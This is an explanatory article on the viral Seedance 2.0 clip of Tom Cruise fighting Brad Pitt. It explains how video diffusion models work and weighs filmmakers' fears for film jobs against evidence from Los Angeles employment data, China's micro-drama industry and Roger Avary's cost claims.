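# Hollywood filmmakers and AI video after the Seedance 2.0 Cruise–Pitt clip

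## The Cruise–Pitt clip and the tool that made it

AI video generators, or video models, are programs that have learned from existing footage to produce moving images and, increasingly, the sound that goes with them. A user types in a written instruction, called a prompt. By early 2026, large companies offered several video models, including Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, Kling from the Chinese firm Kuaishou, and Seedance from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In February 2026, a 15-second clip made with Seedance 2.0 appeared to show Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a ruined rooftop, though neither actor had taken part. The clip set off an argument among Hollywood filmmakers about whether such tools would wreck their industry or leave it much as it was. Some hoped to use them to make films that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

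ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in stages. A limited group of users had it first, according to The Decoder, and ByteDance also opened it to users of Jianying, its video-editing app in China. TechSpot (2026) reproduces a 9 February post on the social network X that shows Seedance footage. ByteDance dated its announcement 12 February, after the clip that made the model famous had come out.

Ruairí Robinson, an Irish director with an Oscar nomination, posted the clip. Kotaku (2026) gives the date as 10 February in its text, but the copy of the post in the same article is dated 11 February. The most likely explanation is that Robinson posted it late on Tuesday the 10th, American time, when it was already Wednesday in Dublin. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote, adding that if the people who say Hollywood is "cooked" were right, then maybe those people were cooked too.

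The clip had sweeping camera angles, stunt choreography, crisp sound effects and haunting music, according to The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026). Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, responded on X: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) dates a longer follow-up from Reese to 11 February, so the first response came within about a day of the clip. Reese's comments spread widely, according to The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*, and the clip drew millions of views.

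Robinson also posted clips of Cruise and Pitt fighting a robot and of Pitt fighting a sword-wielding "zombie ninja". Other users' clips went viral, including an alternate ending to *Game of Thrones*, a scene in which the rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake make peace on *The Tonight Show*, and one in which the ghost from *The Ring* climbs out of a television to pet a cat. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) found clips of Spider-Man fighting Captain America and a rewritten ending to *Stranger Things*, and Deseret News reported twists on *Seinfeld*, *Titanic* and *Shrek*. Most of these clips were fan fiction with the production values of the originals, which helps explain why the studios' lawyers wrote to ByteDance within days.

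### How a video model turns noise into frames

ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture or training data, as the AI newsletter The Batch pointed out in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. But most current video models use a well-known general method that starts from something like television static.

Engineers begin with a very large collection of video clips and written descriptions of them. Raw video is unwieldy. At 24 frames a second, 15 seconds of 720p footage comes to 360 frames and close to a billion colour values. So one neural network compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, and learns to expand that grid back into pictures. The engineers then spoil the compressed clip with random noise. In one common version of the method, if x is the clean clip, ε is pure noise and t is the share of noise between 0 and 1, the spoiled clip is

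z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

A larger network receives z, t and the written description, and the engineers adjust it until its output is close to ε − x, the difference between the noise and the clean clip. After enough examples, it can estimate from a noisy clip and a sentence what kind of footage is under the noise.

Generation runs this process backwards, starting from pure noise (t = 1) and the user's prompt. The network estimates the difference, and the program subtracts a small part of it, repeating this until no noise is left, often after a few dozen steps. Early steps settle the broad layout, such as where two figures stand and which way the camera travels, and later steps add details such as stubble and rain. The frames are usually generated at the same time, and the network relates each part of the clip to the others, which is how a jacket can keep its colour throughout.

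The prompt acts at every step. Many systems make the estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

v = v₀ + w·(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the estimate with the prompt, v₀ is the estimate without it, and w is a number above 1. Raising w makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but also makes clips somewhat less varied and natural. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different clip each time.

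Even so, a text prompt leaves most of a fight unspecified. A sentence about two men brawling on a roof fits many different punches and camera angles, and the model fills in the details with patterns from its training footage. Users can narrow the choice by supplying a reference input, which is a picture, video or sound, along with the prompt. The program feeds it to the network in much the same numerical form as the clip it is making. A photograph can fix a face, a recording can fix a voice, and a video can fix movement. If the user supplies footage of two stunt performers, the model still generates every pixel afresh, but the blows can land where they did in the footage.

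### What was new in Seedance 2.0

Earlier video models mostly produced a single short shot. Seedance 2.0 generates 4 to 15 seconds of video in one go, including several shots and the cuts between them. According to The Batch, characters and settings are more likely to match from shot to shot because the model does not assemble separate clips. ByteDance advertised automatic planning of camera work in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) and said the model could also follow a storyboard.

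The model generates stereo sound together with the picture, including dialogue, effects, background noise and music timed to the action. Users can guide it with an unusually large amount of material, up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips alongside the text prompt. They can also edit an existing clip, for instance by replacing one character, or extend it forwards or backwards in time.

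ByteDance's research group tested the new model on its own benchmark, which scores clips from 1 to 5, and published the results in its technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). For motion in clips made from text alone, Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75, compared with 2.39 for its predecessor, Seedance 1.5, and 3.10 for the best competitor, Kling 3.0. About 67% of Seedance 2.0's clips scored 4 or better for motion, compared with roughly 1% of Seedance 1.5's. For intense sports movement, the category nearest to a fist fight, the average rose from 2.00 to 3.79. If those scores are even roughly fair, people who had judged AI video by the previous version had good reason to be startled.

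A company's assessment of its own product deserves some suspicion, but outside evidence supports this one. On Arena, a site where visitors compare two clips without knowing which models made them, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking by 79 points in early April 2026. Under the site's chess-style scoring, that gap means voters would choose the Seedance clip over its nearest rival's about 61% of the time. The lead was clear but not overwhelming, and within weeks a model from Alibaba had come within 16 points.

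The same technical report lists several faults: small deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases, visual noise, distorted audio, and incorrect lip movements when several people speak. The model also had trouble keeping multiple characters consistent, rendering written text, and making complex edits. Only about 10% of its text-to-video clips got full marks for motion. A director who insisted on that standard might need ten attempts to get one shot, and more to get one that also fits the scene.

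A 90-minute film would need at least 360 of Seedance 2.0's 15-second clips, and faces and rooms would have to look the same from one clip to the next. The tool's native 720p picture also has less than half the pixels of a standard 2K cinema image. The clip was therefore better evidence of what the tool could do with a scene than with a whole film. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026, makes clips of 30 seconds or longer and takes up to 50 reference inputs, according to *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5*, a marketing page on ByteDance's video site Dreamina.

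### The two-line prompt

Much of the alarm rested on Robinson's remark that the prompt was two lines long. The New York Times described a two-sentence prompt "and the click of a button", and Deseret News wrote that the tool had generated the fight "entirely on its own". Robinson gave the length of the prompt in his post but did not say whether he had also used reference inputs. That omission matters because Seedance 2.0 can take a dozen files alongside a two-line prompt.

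On 18 February Aron Peterson, a software developer and writer who has worked in film production and visual effects, published a challenge on the website Shokunin Studio. He said it took him ten seconds to find green-screen footage on Seedance's own site of two stuntmen performing the same fight. The site used the footage as the reference for a different demonstration, an anime-style battle. Peterson put the stunt footage and the Cruise–Pitt clip side by side on YouTube and asked whether the real input had been two lines, the stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces.

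Peterson's supporting arguments are weaker than the comparison itself. One was that the clip has realistic handheld camera movement, which AI models are bad at. That was fair of older models, but ByteDance had improved camera work, among other things. Another was that none of the punches land, as happens when performers are trying not to hurt each other. But a model that learned fighting from films would probably generate misses too, because the punches in those films miss. Peterson also supposed that someone had generated a separate clip for each camera angle and stitched them together, which would have been unnecessary because Seedance 2.0 can produce several angles in one pass.

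The matching choreography is harder to explain away. If the two fights agree blow for blow, the match is not a coincidence. ARY News reported that Robinson's further versions of the scene changed the dialogue, characters and camera angles but kept the core choreography. A text prompt and new random noise would tend to produce a different fight each time, so something else probably kept the movement the same. It may have been the stunt footage, or it may have been Robinson's first clip, used as a reference for the later ones. If it was the first clip, the variations would not be evidence of how that clip was made. The model may also have been trained on the stunt footage and reproduced it from text alone, though there is no direct evidence for this.

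Follow-up reporting did not settle the matter. Kotaku concluded that the scene was probably existing footage with the faces and background replaced. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* found the side-by-side video persuasive, but its writer could not find the stunt footage on Seedance's site, where some of the links were broken. Neither article includes a reply from Robinson or ByteDance. No Film School's earlier *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* traces the clip to a Chinese company, says Robinson only passed it on, and denies that it was made by pasting faces onto stuntmen. No Film School may well be right about the pasting even if Peterson is right too, since a video model working from stunt footage generates a new picture with the same movement rather than pasting faces onto the old one.

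Robinson posted a clip from Seedance 2.0 and described its prompt as two lines long. The model can take its choreography from a reference video, and Peterson published a comparison that at least two outlets found convincing. Nobody has shown what files, if any, were submitted with the prompt, though a reference video looks more likely than not. Calling the clip a con, as some did, goes too far, because ByteDance advertises the ability to transfer movement from one video to another. Dreamina now recommends green-screen footage as an input for this purpose.

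Whether text alone can produce a fight of this quality is a broader question that does not depend on Robinson's files. ByteDance's launch material includes a duel between two swordsmen in a rainy bamboo forest, made from a prompt with no reference inputs. The prompt is nine sentences long and specifies the slow motion, the thunder and the moment when a hat splits open, so someone had already directed the scene in writing. One user on X reported that a seven-word prompt, "a high quality shampoo ad for women", produced an advertisement good enough to alarm ad agencies. Short prompts can therefore give polished results when the user does not much mind what happens in the video, though directors usually do mind.

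The difference has practical consequences for film crews. If two lines of text had been enough, the scene would have needed no fight choreographer, stunt performers, camera operator or composer, and a studio could cut all of those jobs at once. If the model restyled a stunt performance, at least two performers had to learn a fight and somebody had to film it. The work that disappears in that case is mostly building or finding the rooftop, lighting it, hiring two stars for the day, and compositing the shots afterwards. Stunt performers might even appear in more films, under other people's faces, and would have good reason to ask what they were being paid for that.

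Filmmakers took positions before the dispute was resolved. Reese told The New York Times that the clip had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, had seen many Seedance clips on her social media accounts and told the newspaper, "I haven't seen anything good yet." Roger Avary, who co-wrote *Pulp Fiction*, was enthusiastic and had three AI-driven features in production.

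## The filmmakers who expected ruin, and those who were unimpressed

Most coverage quoted Rhett Reese's first post, which said it was "likely over for us". He laid out an argument in later posts, several of which Corbelle Fraga reproduces in *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt*. Reese predicted that "in next to no time" one person at a computer would make a movie "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". If that person was no good, the film would "suck", but someone with Christopher Nolan's talent and taste would soon come along and make one that was "tremendous". Because anyone could afford expensive-looking pictures, he argued, a film's quality would depend on the talent behind it and no longer on the capital.

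Reese told The New York Times that the terror came from the fact that an AI screenplay would be cheaper than one of his. If studios take the cheaper route whenever they find one, people will lose their careers, and he expected that to happen "all over the place". He counted himself among those at risk.

The job losses he predicts could happen even if no one with Nolan's talent ever makes a whole film alone, because a studio can drop its storyboard artists long before that is possible. The screenplay example depends on language models rather than video generators, so a 15-second fight is no evidence of how well AI writes scripts. The Writers Guild had already won guarantees on credits and pay in its 2023 strike, but these do not oblige a studio to order as many scripts as before.

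Reese also saw a benefit. In a post that appears in RedShark News' *Seedance 2 AI Seriously Spooks Hollywood, Draws Condemnation*, he called Hollywood a gatekeeper that keeps "young/poor people away from creative levers". Young people without capital would use these tools to impress it, "and amazing stuff will result". He expected Hollywood to be both transformed and badly damaged, or "revolutionized/decimated". An enthusiast such as Roger Avary could accept nearly all of this forecast, but the two differ over how much the harm matters. Reese told The New York Times that he would wave a magic wand and make AI disappear from the creative field if he could, even though young filmmakers would lose the opportunity he described. His friends are among those who stand to lose from AI, while the people who would gain are still unknown.

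### Campbell's "averaging machines"

Heather Anne Campbell disputed the forecast and was not yet worried about her job. The Seedance clips she had seen were mostly anime, science fiction and superhero battles, and she found nothing in them poignant or even provocative. She told The New York Times that people were "swept up by the circus". She thought tools like Seedance were at best "averaging machines" and that nobody had ever made the greatest art quickly or impersonally.

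The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* was ruder, calling the Cruise–Pitt clip "another crappy AI video" and siding with a fan who had told Reese it looked terrible. Reese told the doubters in general that anyone who truly thought the clip was slop had nothing to worry about.

Campbell made two claims, and they need different evidence. "I haven't seen anything good yet" describes about a week of clips, most of them by strangers trying out a new tool on other people's characters, and one good film would overturn it. In *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, The Verge's critic was partly won over by *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, a short that features two versions of the Chinese director. The critic still found continuity errors among the background figures, but thought the short showed that skilled filmmakers can make "passable things" by working around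 the tool's limits. "Passable" is weaker praise than "poignant", so Campbell could reasonably say that her point stands.

The phrase "averaging machines" is a claim about what the tools can ever do, and it is partly true in a literal sense. When a video model starts from nearly pure noise, many clean clips could lie underneath, and the model is trained to estimate their average. If it stopped there, the result would be a blur. But it works in small steps and gradually settles on one clip, which can in principle be as odd as anything in the training footage. The output tends towards the typical mainly because of the prompt-following setting and the stock patterns that fill in whatever a prompt leaves out.

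A lazy prompt therefore does tend to produce a conventional clip, as Campbell saw, but that doesn't mean a demanding director will get one. A film made with AI would count against her view if people who know the director's earlier work could recognise the style, or if it moved people who dislike AI. If talented directors have good tools for several years and their films all look alike, she was right. Fan fiction on social media is poor evidence either way, because the people making it were mostly trying to imitate something.

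Even if Campbell is right about art, she may be wrong to feel safe, because a lot of film work is not meant to be breathtaking. A director who needs forty people to cross a street behind the hero doesn't want any of them to be provocative. Reese's answer to his critics has the same flaw, because slop can put people out of work if it is cheap enough and audiences keep watching it.

### Which jobs are most exposed

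Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, discussed the clip's consequences with the Sydney Morning Herald in February 2026. This account of her comments comes from an AI-written retelling of the Herald's report, The Daily Perspective's *When AI Can Make Brad Pitt Fight Tom Cruise* (2026). Weatherall was most concerned about what she regards as the industry's middle class. Her examples were storyboard artists, junior visual effects editors and Foley artists (who record sounds such as footsteps and slamming doors in time with the picture). She was unsure whether new work would appear for them.

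Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) gives the best account of why these jobs are vulnerable. The economists Patrick Adler and Taner Osman interviewed more than 20 Californians in visual effects, animation, editing and software for the report. The interviewees found AI reliable for tasks whose results anyone could check at a glance, such as tracing an actor's outline frame by frame (rotoscoping), erasing a stunt wire, logging footage, or stretching a piece of music to fit a scene. It did badly at work that called for taste. Beginners are vulnerable because studios give them most of the easily checked tasks.

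Otis College concluded that AI was replacing "tasks, not workers", and none of its interviewees said AI had taken over an entire role. But one video editor described something close to that, saying there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only talk of "these great tools that you could use".

Storyboard work is vulnerable to AI because storyboards don't have to be perfect. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of news coverage from the first half of 2025 and interviews with visual effects workers, found that the workers valued AI mainly for early ideas and rapid prototypes. The tools could not yet provide the fidelity and continuity that finished shots required, and using them for those shots carried legal risks. The study predates Seedance 2.0, so AI is probably usable for more of the work now. Foley artists face a newer problem because Seedance 2.0 generates sound effects such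 as footsteps along with the video.

Audience opposition to AI gives dubbing actors little protection. In a British YouGov poll described by Duke University, 48% of respondents found it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI, but a majority accepted it for translation, dubbing and visual effects. Background and stunt performers are also exposed, because a video model can generate a crowded street for about the same price as an empty one. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, described a Chinese production that kept its core crew of roughly 30 but lost around ten stunt and effects jobs after its makers cut the relevant scenes or generated them with AI.

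Replacing people with AI does not always save money. The owner of a visual effects company told Otis College about a television production where the wages of 15 artists "fixing the AI" cancelled out the savings. This is one story from someone who sells the traditional alternative, but it fits the low share of flawless clips in ByteDance's own tests.

Surveys of bosses are less useful. *AI and visual effects*, an article from Auckland University of Technology, cites one in which 75% of 300 entertainment leaders said generative AI had contributed to eliminating, reducing or consolidating jobs in their divisions. But the survey dates from early 2024, when video models were still very poor, and an executive could have answered yes after merging two jobs.

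### Los Angeles lost over a third of its film jobs before the tools were any good

Filmmakers who expect ruin can point to the employment figures. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the American film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the total. Los Angeles County averaged 92,454 film and television jobs in 2025, 36.3% fewer than at the 2022 peak, according to a county study covered by Hall (2026) in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*.

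Video models almost certainly caused little of this decline up to the end of 2025. It began in late 2022, and three years later ByteDance's best model was still Seedance 1.5, which rarely scored well for motion in the company's own tests and could not have replaced a third of a studio's workforce.

Two other causes account for much of the loss. One is the end of the streaming boom, when companies that had spent more on shows than they earned from subscribers began to cut back. The county study counted 260 American streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025. The media scholars Miranda Banks and Kate Fortmueller, who wrote *Boom to Bust* about this period, argued at a panel that streaming had dismantled the old system of pay and residuals before AI arrived (UCI School of Social Ecology, *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*).

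The other cause is that productions left Los Angeles. Film production in the county fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county study attributes more than three-quarters of that drop to lost market share. So people still made most of those films with cameras and crews, but somewhere else. But the data company Luminate (2026) found that many other production hubs were struggling too.

The same forces were at work in 2026. Location filming in Los Angeles fell by 12% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, and TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026) attributes the drop to reality television leaving the city. In the third quarter crews filmed for 4,171 days, 4.8% fewer than a year earlier and almost 29% below the five-year average. But Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that shoot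 days for film and television were roughly level, and television comedies rose from 79 days to 193. California had expanded its tax credit, and productions that received it made up 40% of scripted location shooting. Tax credits evidently still affect these numbers a good deal, though shoot days don't measure jobs lost in editing.

Otis College went further than the dates and tried to test for an effect of AI directly. Its headline finding is that California's film, television and sound employment has fallen by 29.6% since late 2022 and that AI "is not responsible" for the state's creative job losses. The economists took payroll counts from unemployment insurance records and used a method called shift-share analysis, which splits a change in employment into three parts:

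change = national growth + industry trend + regional shift

The first part is the change in jobs expected if California's creative sectors had grown at the same rate as the whole American economy. The second adjusts for how each industry did nationally, and the third is the remainder, which the method attributes to California itself. Of the 114,000 creative jobs the state lost, the study attributes about half to industry trends and the other half, 57,000, to California.

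This split is weaker evidence about AI than it may appear. If AI destroyed film jobs in every state at once, the losses would show up as an industry trend. The figures also don't add up. The study covers nine creative sectors and gives the largest California-specific losses as 4,500, 4,500, 4,100 and 4,000 jobs. Even if the other five sectors had each lost 4,000, the total would be about 37,000, well short of 57,000.

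The study's other test, which is more relevant, ranked creative occupations by three existing measures of exposure to AI and found that jobs in the most exposed quarter had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Writers and artists had gained jobs since the release of ChatGPT, while actors and dancers, who scored as much less exposed, had lost jobs. This is decent evidence that language models had not caused heavy job losses in creative work by 2025, and it should reassure Reese a little about screenplays, though most writers are not screenwriters. But one of the measures is based on which tasks a language model could do, and another dates from 2021, so the ranking that shows actors as fairly safe was not designed to account for video generators like Seedance.

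Otis College is very probably right about 2022 to 2025, but its data end just before the tool that frightened Reese appeared. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Politano found that job losses had accelerated in recent months, and thought the clearest sign of AI's influence was that every digital branch of the arts was shrinking while in-person entertainment grew. Viewers leaving television for social media would produce much the same pattern, and Politano acknowledges that the causes are hard to separate. Studios make this harder by saying little about their use of AI, because they fear provoking a public backlash and weakening their copyrights. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* (2026) reports that Los Angeles County's film and sound industry lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May and links the losses to AI, but it doesn't show that AI caused any of them.

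AI may well have contributed to the 2026 losses, but these figures cannot isolate its effect. Studios are hiring for AI. Almost 30 of the 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June involved it, according to a Los Angeles Times count cited in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026).

### Where the jobs did go

The clearest case of displacement comes from China's micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones, usually in episodes of a minute or two. Before the switch to AI, they supported an estimated 219,000 direct jobs and 428,000 indirect ones, according to an industry association cited in Yicai Global's *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*.

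In Hengdian, a town of film studios in Zhejiang province, a micro-drama actor could earn 800 to 1,500 yuan (roughly $115 to $220) a day. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the work disappeared after the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026 because companies had begun to generate their series with tools such as Seedance 2.0. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV showing that by July leading actors' pay had fallen by more than half and that of mid-tier actors by more than 80% on average. The lowest-paid extras were getting less than 100 yuan a day. Some actors now play martial arts heroes for tourists.

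The collapse in pay is better evidence of displacement than the more dramatic number people often cite, the share of short dramas made with AI. The news site gen-ai.news (2026), in *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers…*, reports that companies released 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter and made 95% of them with AI, which it calls "near-total displacement". The remaining 5% still comes to 6,400 live-action series in three months. The percentage is so high partly because the number of AI series grew so much, and it would have risen even if nobody had cancelled a shoot.

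ByteDance, which sells Seedance, also owns Hongguo, a major platform for these dramas. Caixin Global reports that Hongguo cut its subsidies for live-action productions, and that some small companies then closed or switched to AI. Some of the lost work at Hengdian was due to that cut, but the reporting doesn't show how much.

AI should spread more slowly in Hollywood than in Hengdian because Hollywood's films are longer and play on bigger screens, and its union contracts restrict digital copies of performers. Still, China offers a direct test of whether mediocre AI work is a threat. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress who used to have as many micro-drama roles as she wanted, lost nearly all of that work in 2026. She told Australia's ABC that she is "obsessed" with the AI series that replaced her and falls asleep listening to them (*AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head*,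 2026).

### Do cheaper films mean more work?

Enthusiasts reply that people who count lost jobs assume a fixed number of films, but that companies will make more if films become cheaper. Brad Pitt is one advocate of this view. Righini Carrington (2026), a director writing in *Broadcast*, reports that Pitt told *Esquire* that AI could get films costing $40 million to $90 million made again by cutting the price of their effects. Studios have largely stopped approving such films. A film made only because its effects became affordable would create jobs for actors, drivers and caterers.

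Hollywood already sends much of its effects work abroad. Bryn Mooser, who runs the AI film company Asteria, told Vanity Fair (2025) that by embracing AI early, Hollywood could turn that work into a homegrown industry. This might be good for Los Angeles, but as the work moved there, effects artists as a whole could easily end up with fewer jobs.

Whether the general argument works depends on a simple product:

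jobs = number of productions × jobs per production

The Chinese crew went from about 40 people to 30. With crews that size, companies would have to make a third more series to keep employment level, which is quite plausible. If a team of three replaced the 40, they would have to make more than thirteen times as many. A fully generated series has no on-screen actors, so making more of them would not bring those actors' work back.

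A producer in Xi'an told Yicai Global, in *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*, that an 80-episode series used to cost over 400,000 yuan, including more than 300,000 for actors. With AI it costs a little over 100,000. The producer could spend the entire saving on three more AI series, and none of it would go to actors.

Output in China did rise, to about 1,600 new AI micro-dramas a day in the first half of 2026, according to government figures in the ABC report. The format barely existed a year earlier. Some of these series gave people a chance they would not otherwise have had. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery about monsters, and each of its first three episodes drew more than a million likes. One of the three, Hu Hai, said in Li and Li (2026), *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry*,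 that live action had been too expensive for small teams, so their series probably took no work from a film crew. Some experienced people have also found new work. At the company in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026), former animators, cinematographers and effects artists help build the production system.

How many jobs the new series support depends on how many people work on each one and for how long. If every series kept three people busy for a month, 1,600 launches a day would employ about 144,000 people at any one time. If each took one person a week, the figure would be about 11,000. The first figure is about two-thirds of the 219,000 direct jobs the sector had before. The second is about 5%, which would be a catastrophe. With one-person crews, the total is likely to be nearer the lower figure.

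The evidence that cheaper films will create work in Hollywood is mostly testimony. Righini Carrington says that almost none of the finalists at the AI Movie Awards could have been made on their budgets without AI, but he helps run the awards and built them around such films. Los Angeles County's share of American wide releases with budgets below $20 million rose from 8.3% in the three years to 2021 to 12.3% over the next four. However, a larger share does not show that more of these films were made, and most of the rise came too early for video models to explain it.

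Weatherall also pointed out that distribution and marketing stay expensive however little a film costs to make. Cinemas and festivals can show only so many films, while a phone app has room for 1,600 new serials a day, which helps explain why the boom happened there first. Los Angeles County's study covers the format too and recommends more workforce training for "emerging sectors such as micro and vertical dramas". In China, AI now generates the actors, voices and scenes in more than 90% of new dramas of this kind.

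## Roger Avary's case: cheaper effects and easier money

Roger Avary had turned to AI well before the Cruise–Pitt clip appeared. He shared an Oscar with Quentin Tarantino for *Pulp Fiction*, directed *Killing Zoe* and *The Rules of Attraction*, and co-wrote the 2007 computer-animated fantasy film *Beowulf*. He appeared on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* on 11 February 2026, according to JRE Library's *#2452* (2026). He told Rogan that getting a film made in the ordinary way was "almost impossible", but that after he built a technology company "basically making AI movies", investors came in and he was now in production on three films.

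Parkel quotes the remarks at length in *Pulp Fiction co-writer says it was ‘impossible’ to sell his movies*. Avary described a family Christmas film that would be in cinemas for the 2026 holidays, a faith-based film for Easter 2027, and a "big romantic war epic" with no date. He gave no titles. According to the time stamps in an automated summary, Spoken Goods' *#2452* (2026), he made his whole case in less than three minutes near the end of a three-hour conversation, so his figures are better read as a director's rough estimates than as a budget.

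The episode came out within a day of the clip, and Ruimy (2026) discussed the two together in *Roger Avary Says He Couldn't Get a Movie Made*. Avary had spent the previous year building the company, so the clip cannot have caused his change of course. Most of his experience must have come from video models older than Seedance 2.0, which makes his claims about cost a little more credible than if he had based them on a 15-second clip.

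### The companies behind the three films

Avary announced on X that his company, General Cinema Dynamics, was "working closely with" Massive AI Studios to bring feature-length AI productions to cinemas, according to Soap Central's *Pulp Fiction co-writer Roger Avary embraces AI filmmaking with three films*. Massive, also known as Massive Studios, is a production company that Reza Sixo Safai, Alex Patrascu and Mike Ewing founded to work with AI from the start. It was well established by October 2025, when the video software firm Topaz Labs profiled it in *Creating the Impossible with AI*.

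Neither company has explained how much of each film the AI will generate. Massive said on X that the films would blend traditional filmmaking with AI, according to JoBlo's *Roger Avary Is the Latest to Go All-In on AI*. JoBlo could not tell whether actors would appear on camera. This affects the budget a good deal, because filming actors requires a crew.

Avary is a surprising convert. He and Tarantino host a podcast about old films in which, as JoBlo points out, they often praise VHS tapes and film prints over newer formats. Earlier in the Rogan episode, according to the Spoken Goods summary, the conversation covered how expensive film stock had forced directors to prepare carefully, and how the ease of digital cameras could take some of the magic out of a performance. If cheap retakes make directors careless, a video model should worry him more than a digital camera.

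Avary also had personal reasons for struggling to raise money. Ruimy counts four features directed by Avary since 1993. The Playlist's *‘Paradise Lost’* (2026) says that he went to jail after a drink-driving crash that killed a passenger, and Soap Central attributes a decade away from the industry to his manslaughter conviction. His difficulties are therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for directors in general to raise money. But JoBlo's editor agreed with him about the wider problem, and wrote that even established filmmakers struggle to finance mid-budget films.

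Avary made two independent arguments on the podcast: that AI has made visual effects enormously cheaper, and that investors will pay for almost anything with "AI" in front of it.

### "All it is, is visual effects"

Avary acknowledged that many people were against AI. "But all it is, is visual effects," he said, adding that he had experience with those from *Beowulf*. He said work that used to cost $1 million a minute now cost $5,000 a minute to do "really, really well".

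*Beowulf* is a good precedent for Avary's use of AI. Its actors performed in suits covered with markers, computers recorded their movements, and artists then built new bodies and a kingdom around them. A video model that takes its choreography from footage of stunt performers does something similar with far less labour. Few people would say that *Beowulf* had no actors, and if Avary's films start from real performances, "visual effects" is a fair description of what the AI adds.

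The description fits a fully generated film much less well. An effects artist usually changes a shot that a director has already staged and actors have already performed. A video model working from text alone also supplies the performances, lighting and camera movement, and often the voices. Calling all of that "visual effects" leaves out most of what actors and cinematographers object to.

Video models also give directors less control than effects houses do. If a director asks for a dragon's left wing to be larger, an effects house will change only the wing, while a video model may alter the dragon's face as well. The gap has narrowed. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 2026, in a story that the Miami Herald carried as *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*, that ByteDance had introduced prompts tied to a timeline, so filmmakers could select a moment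 in a clip and adjust it. Every correction that still goes wrong takes up somebody's time, and that time affects the budget more than the price of the video does.

### Was it ever $1 million a minute?

For a 90-minute film, Avary's two rates give

90 × $1,000,000 = $90 million

90 × $5,000 = $450,000

The second figure is one two-hundredth of the first. A saving that large would change which films people could afford to make, so both rates are worth checking.

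The rate of $1 million a minute is reasonable for a large animated film or an effects spectacle. *Beowulf* itself reportedly cost about $150 million and runs just under two hours, which works out to about $1.3 million a minute. AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025) puts the typical cost of a film like the AI-assisted cartoon *Critterz* at $100 million to $200 million. For a 90-minute film, that is $1.1 million to $2.2 million a minute.

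Most films cost far less than that. Fortune (2026) reports that the horror film *Obsession*, by the 26-year-old YouTube director Curry Barker, had a budget of $750,000. At 90 minutes, that would be about $8,300 a minute for a film with real actors and no need for a video model. Barker's earlier found-footage film, *Milk & Serial*, lasts about an hour and cost $800, or roughly $13 a minute.

AI therefore saves the most on things that are expensive to film, such as armies, cities and angels, and very little on a scene with two frightened people in a flat. Avary's war epic should benefit a great deal. His Christmas film may also benefit, depending on how much of it takes place in costly settings such as the North Pole.

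A hybrid film falls somewhere in between. Suppose that 20 of its 90 minutes need elaborate effects and that the other 70 cost as much per minute as *Obsession*. The effects cost $20 million at Avary's old rate and $100,000 at his new one, while the ordinary scenes cost about $583,000 in both cases. The total falls from about $20.6 million to about $683,000. Most of the remaining cost is live-action filming, so even cheaper AI would save little more.

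### What $5,000 a minute has to pay for

Generating the video accounts for very little of Avary's $5,000. The Los Angeles Times cited prices from Artificial Analysis, which tracks the cost and performance of AI models: a minute of video with sound cost $9 with Seedance and $24 with Google's Veo. Jason Zada, who is directing a hybrid horror film with Seedance, told the newspaper that 15 seconds of high-definition video cost him only $5, or $20 a minute. That is more than twice the other Seedance price, possibly because he pays for a higher resolution.

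At these prices, one pass through a 90-minute film costs between $810 and $2,160. Nobody keeps every clip, though, so a better estimate is

cost = (length × price per minute ÷ share kept) + everything else

If the filmmakers keep one generated second in ten, the generation costs 90 × $24 ÷ 0.1, or $21,600, at Veo's price. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, although it happens to match the share of Seedance 2.0's clips that got full marks for motion in ByteDance's own tests.

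| Price of generation | 90 minutes, everything kept | 90 minutes, one second in ten kept | Share of Avary's $450,000 if one in ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance, $9 a minute | $810 | $8,100 | 1.8% |
| Zada's estimate, $20 a minute | $1,800 | $18,000 | 4.0% |
| Veo, $24 a minute | $2,160 | $21,600 | 4.8% |

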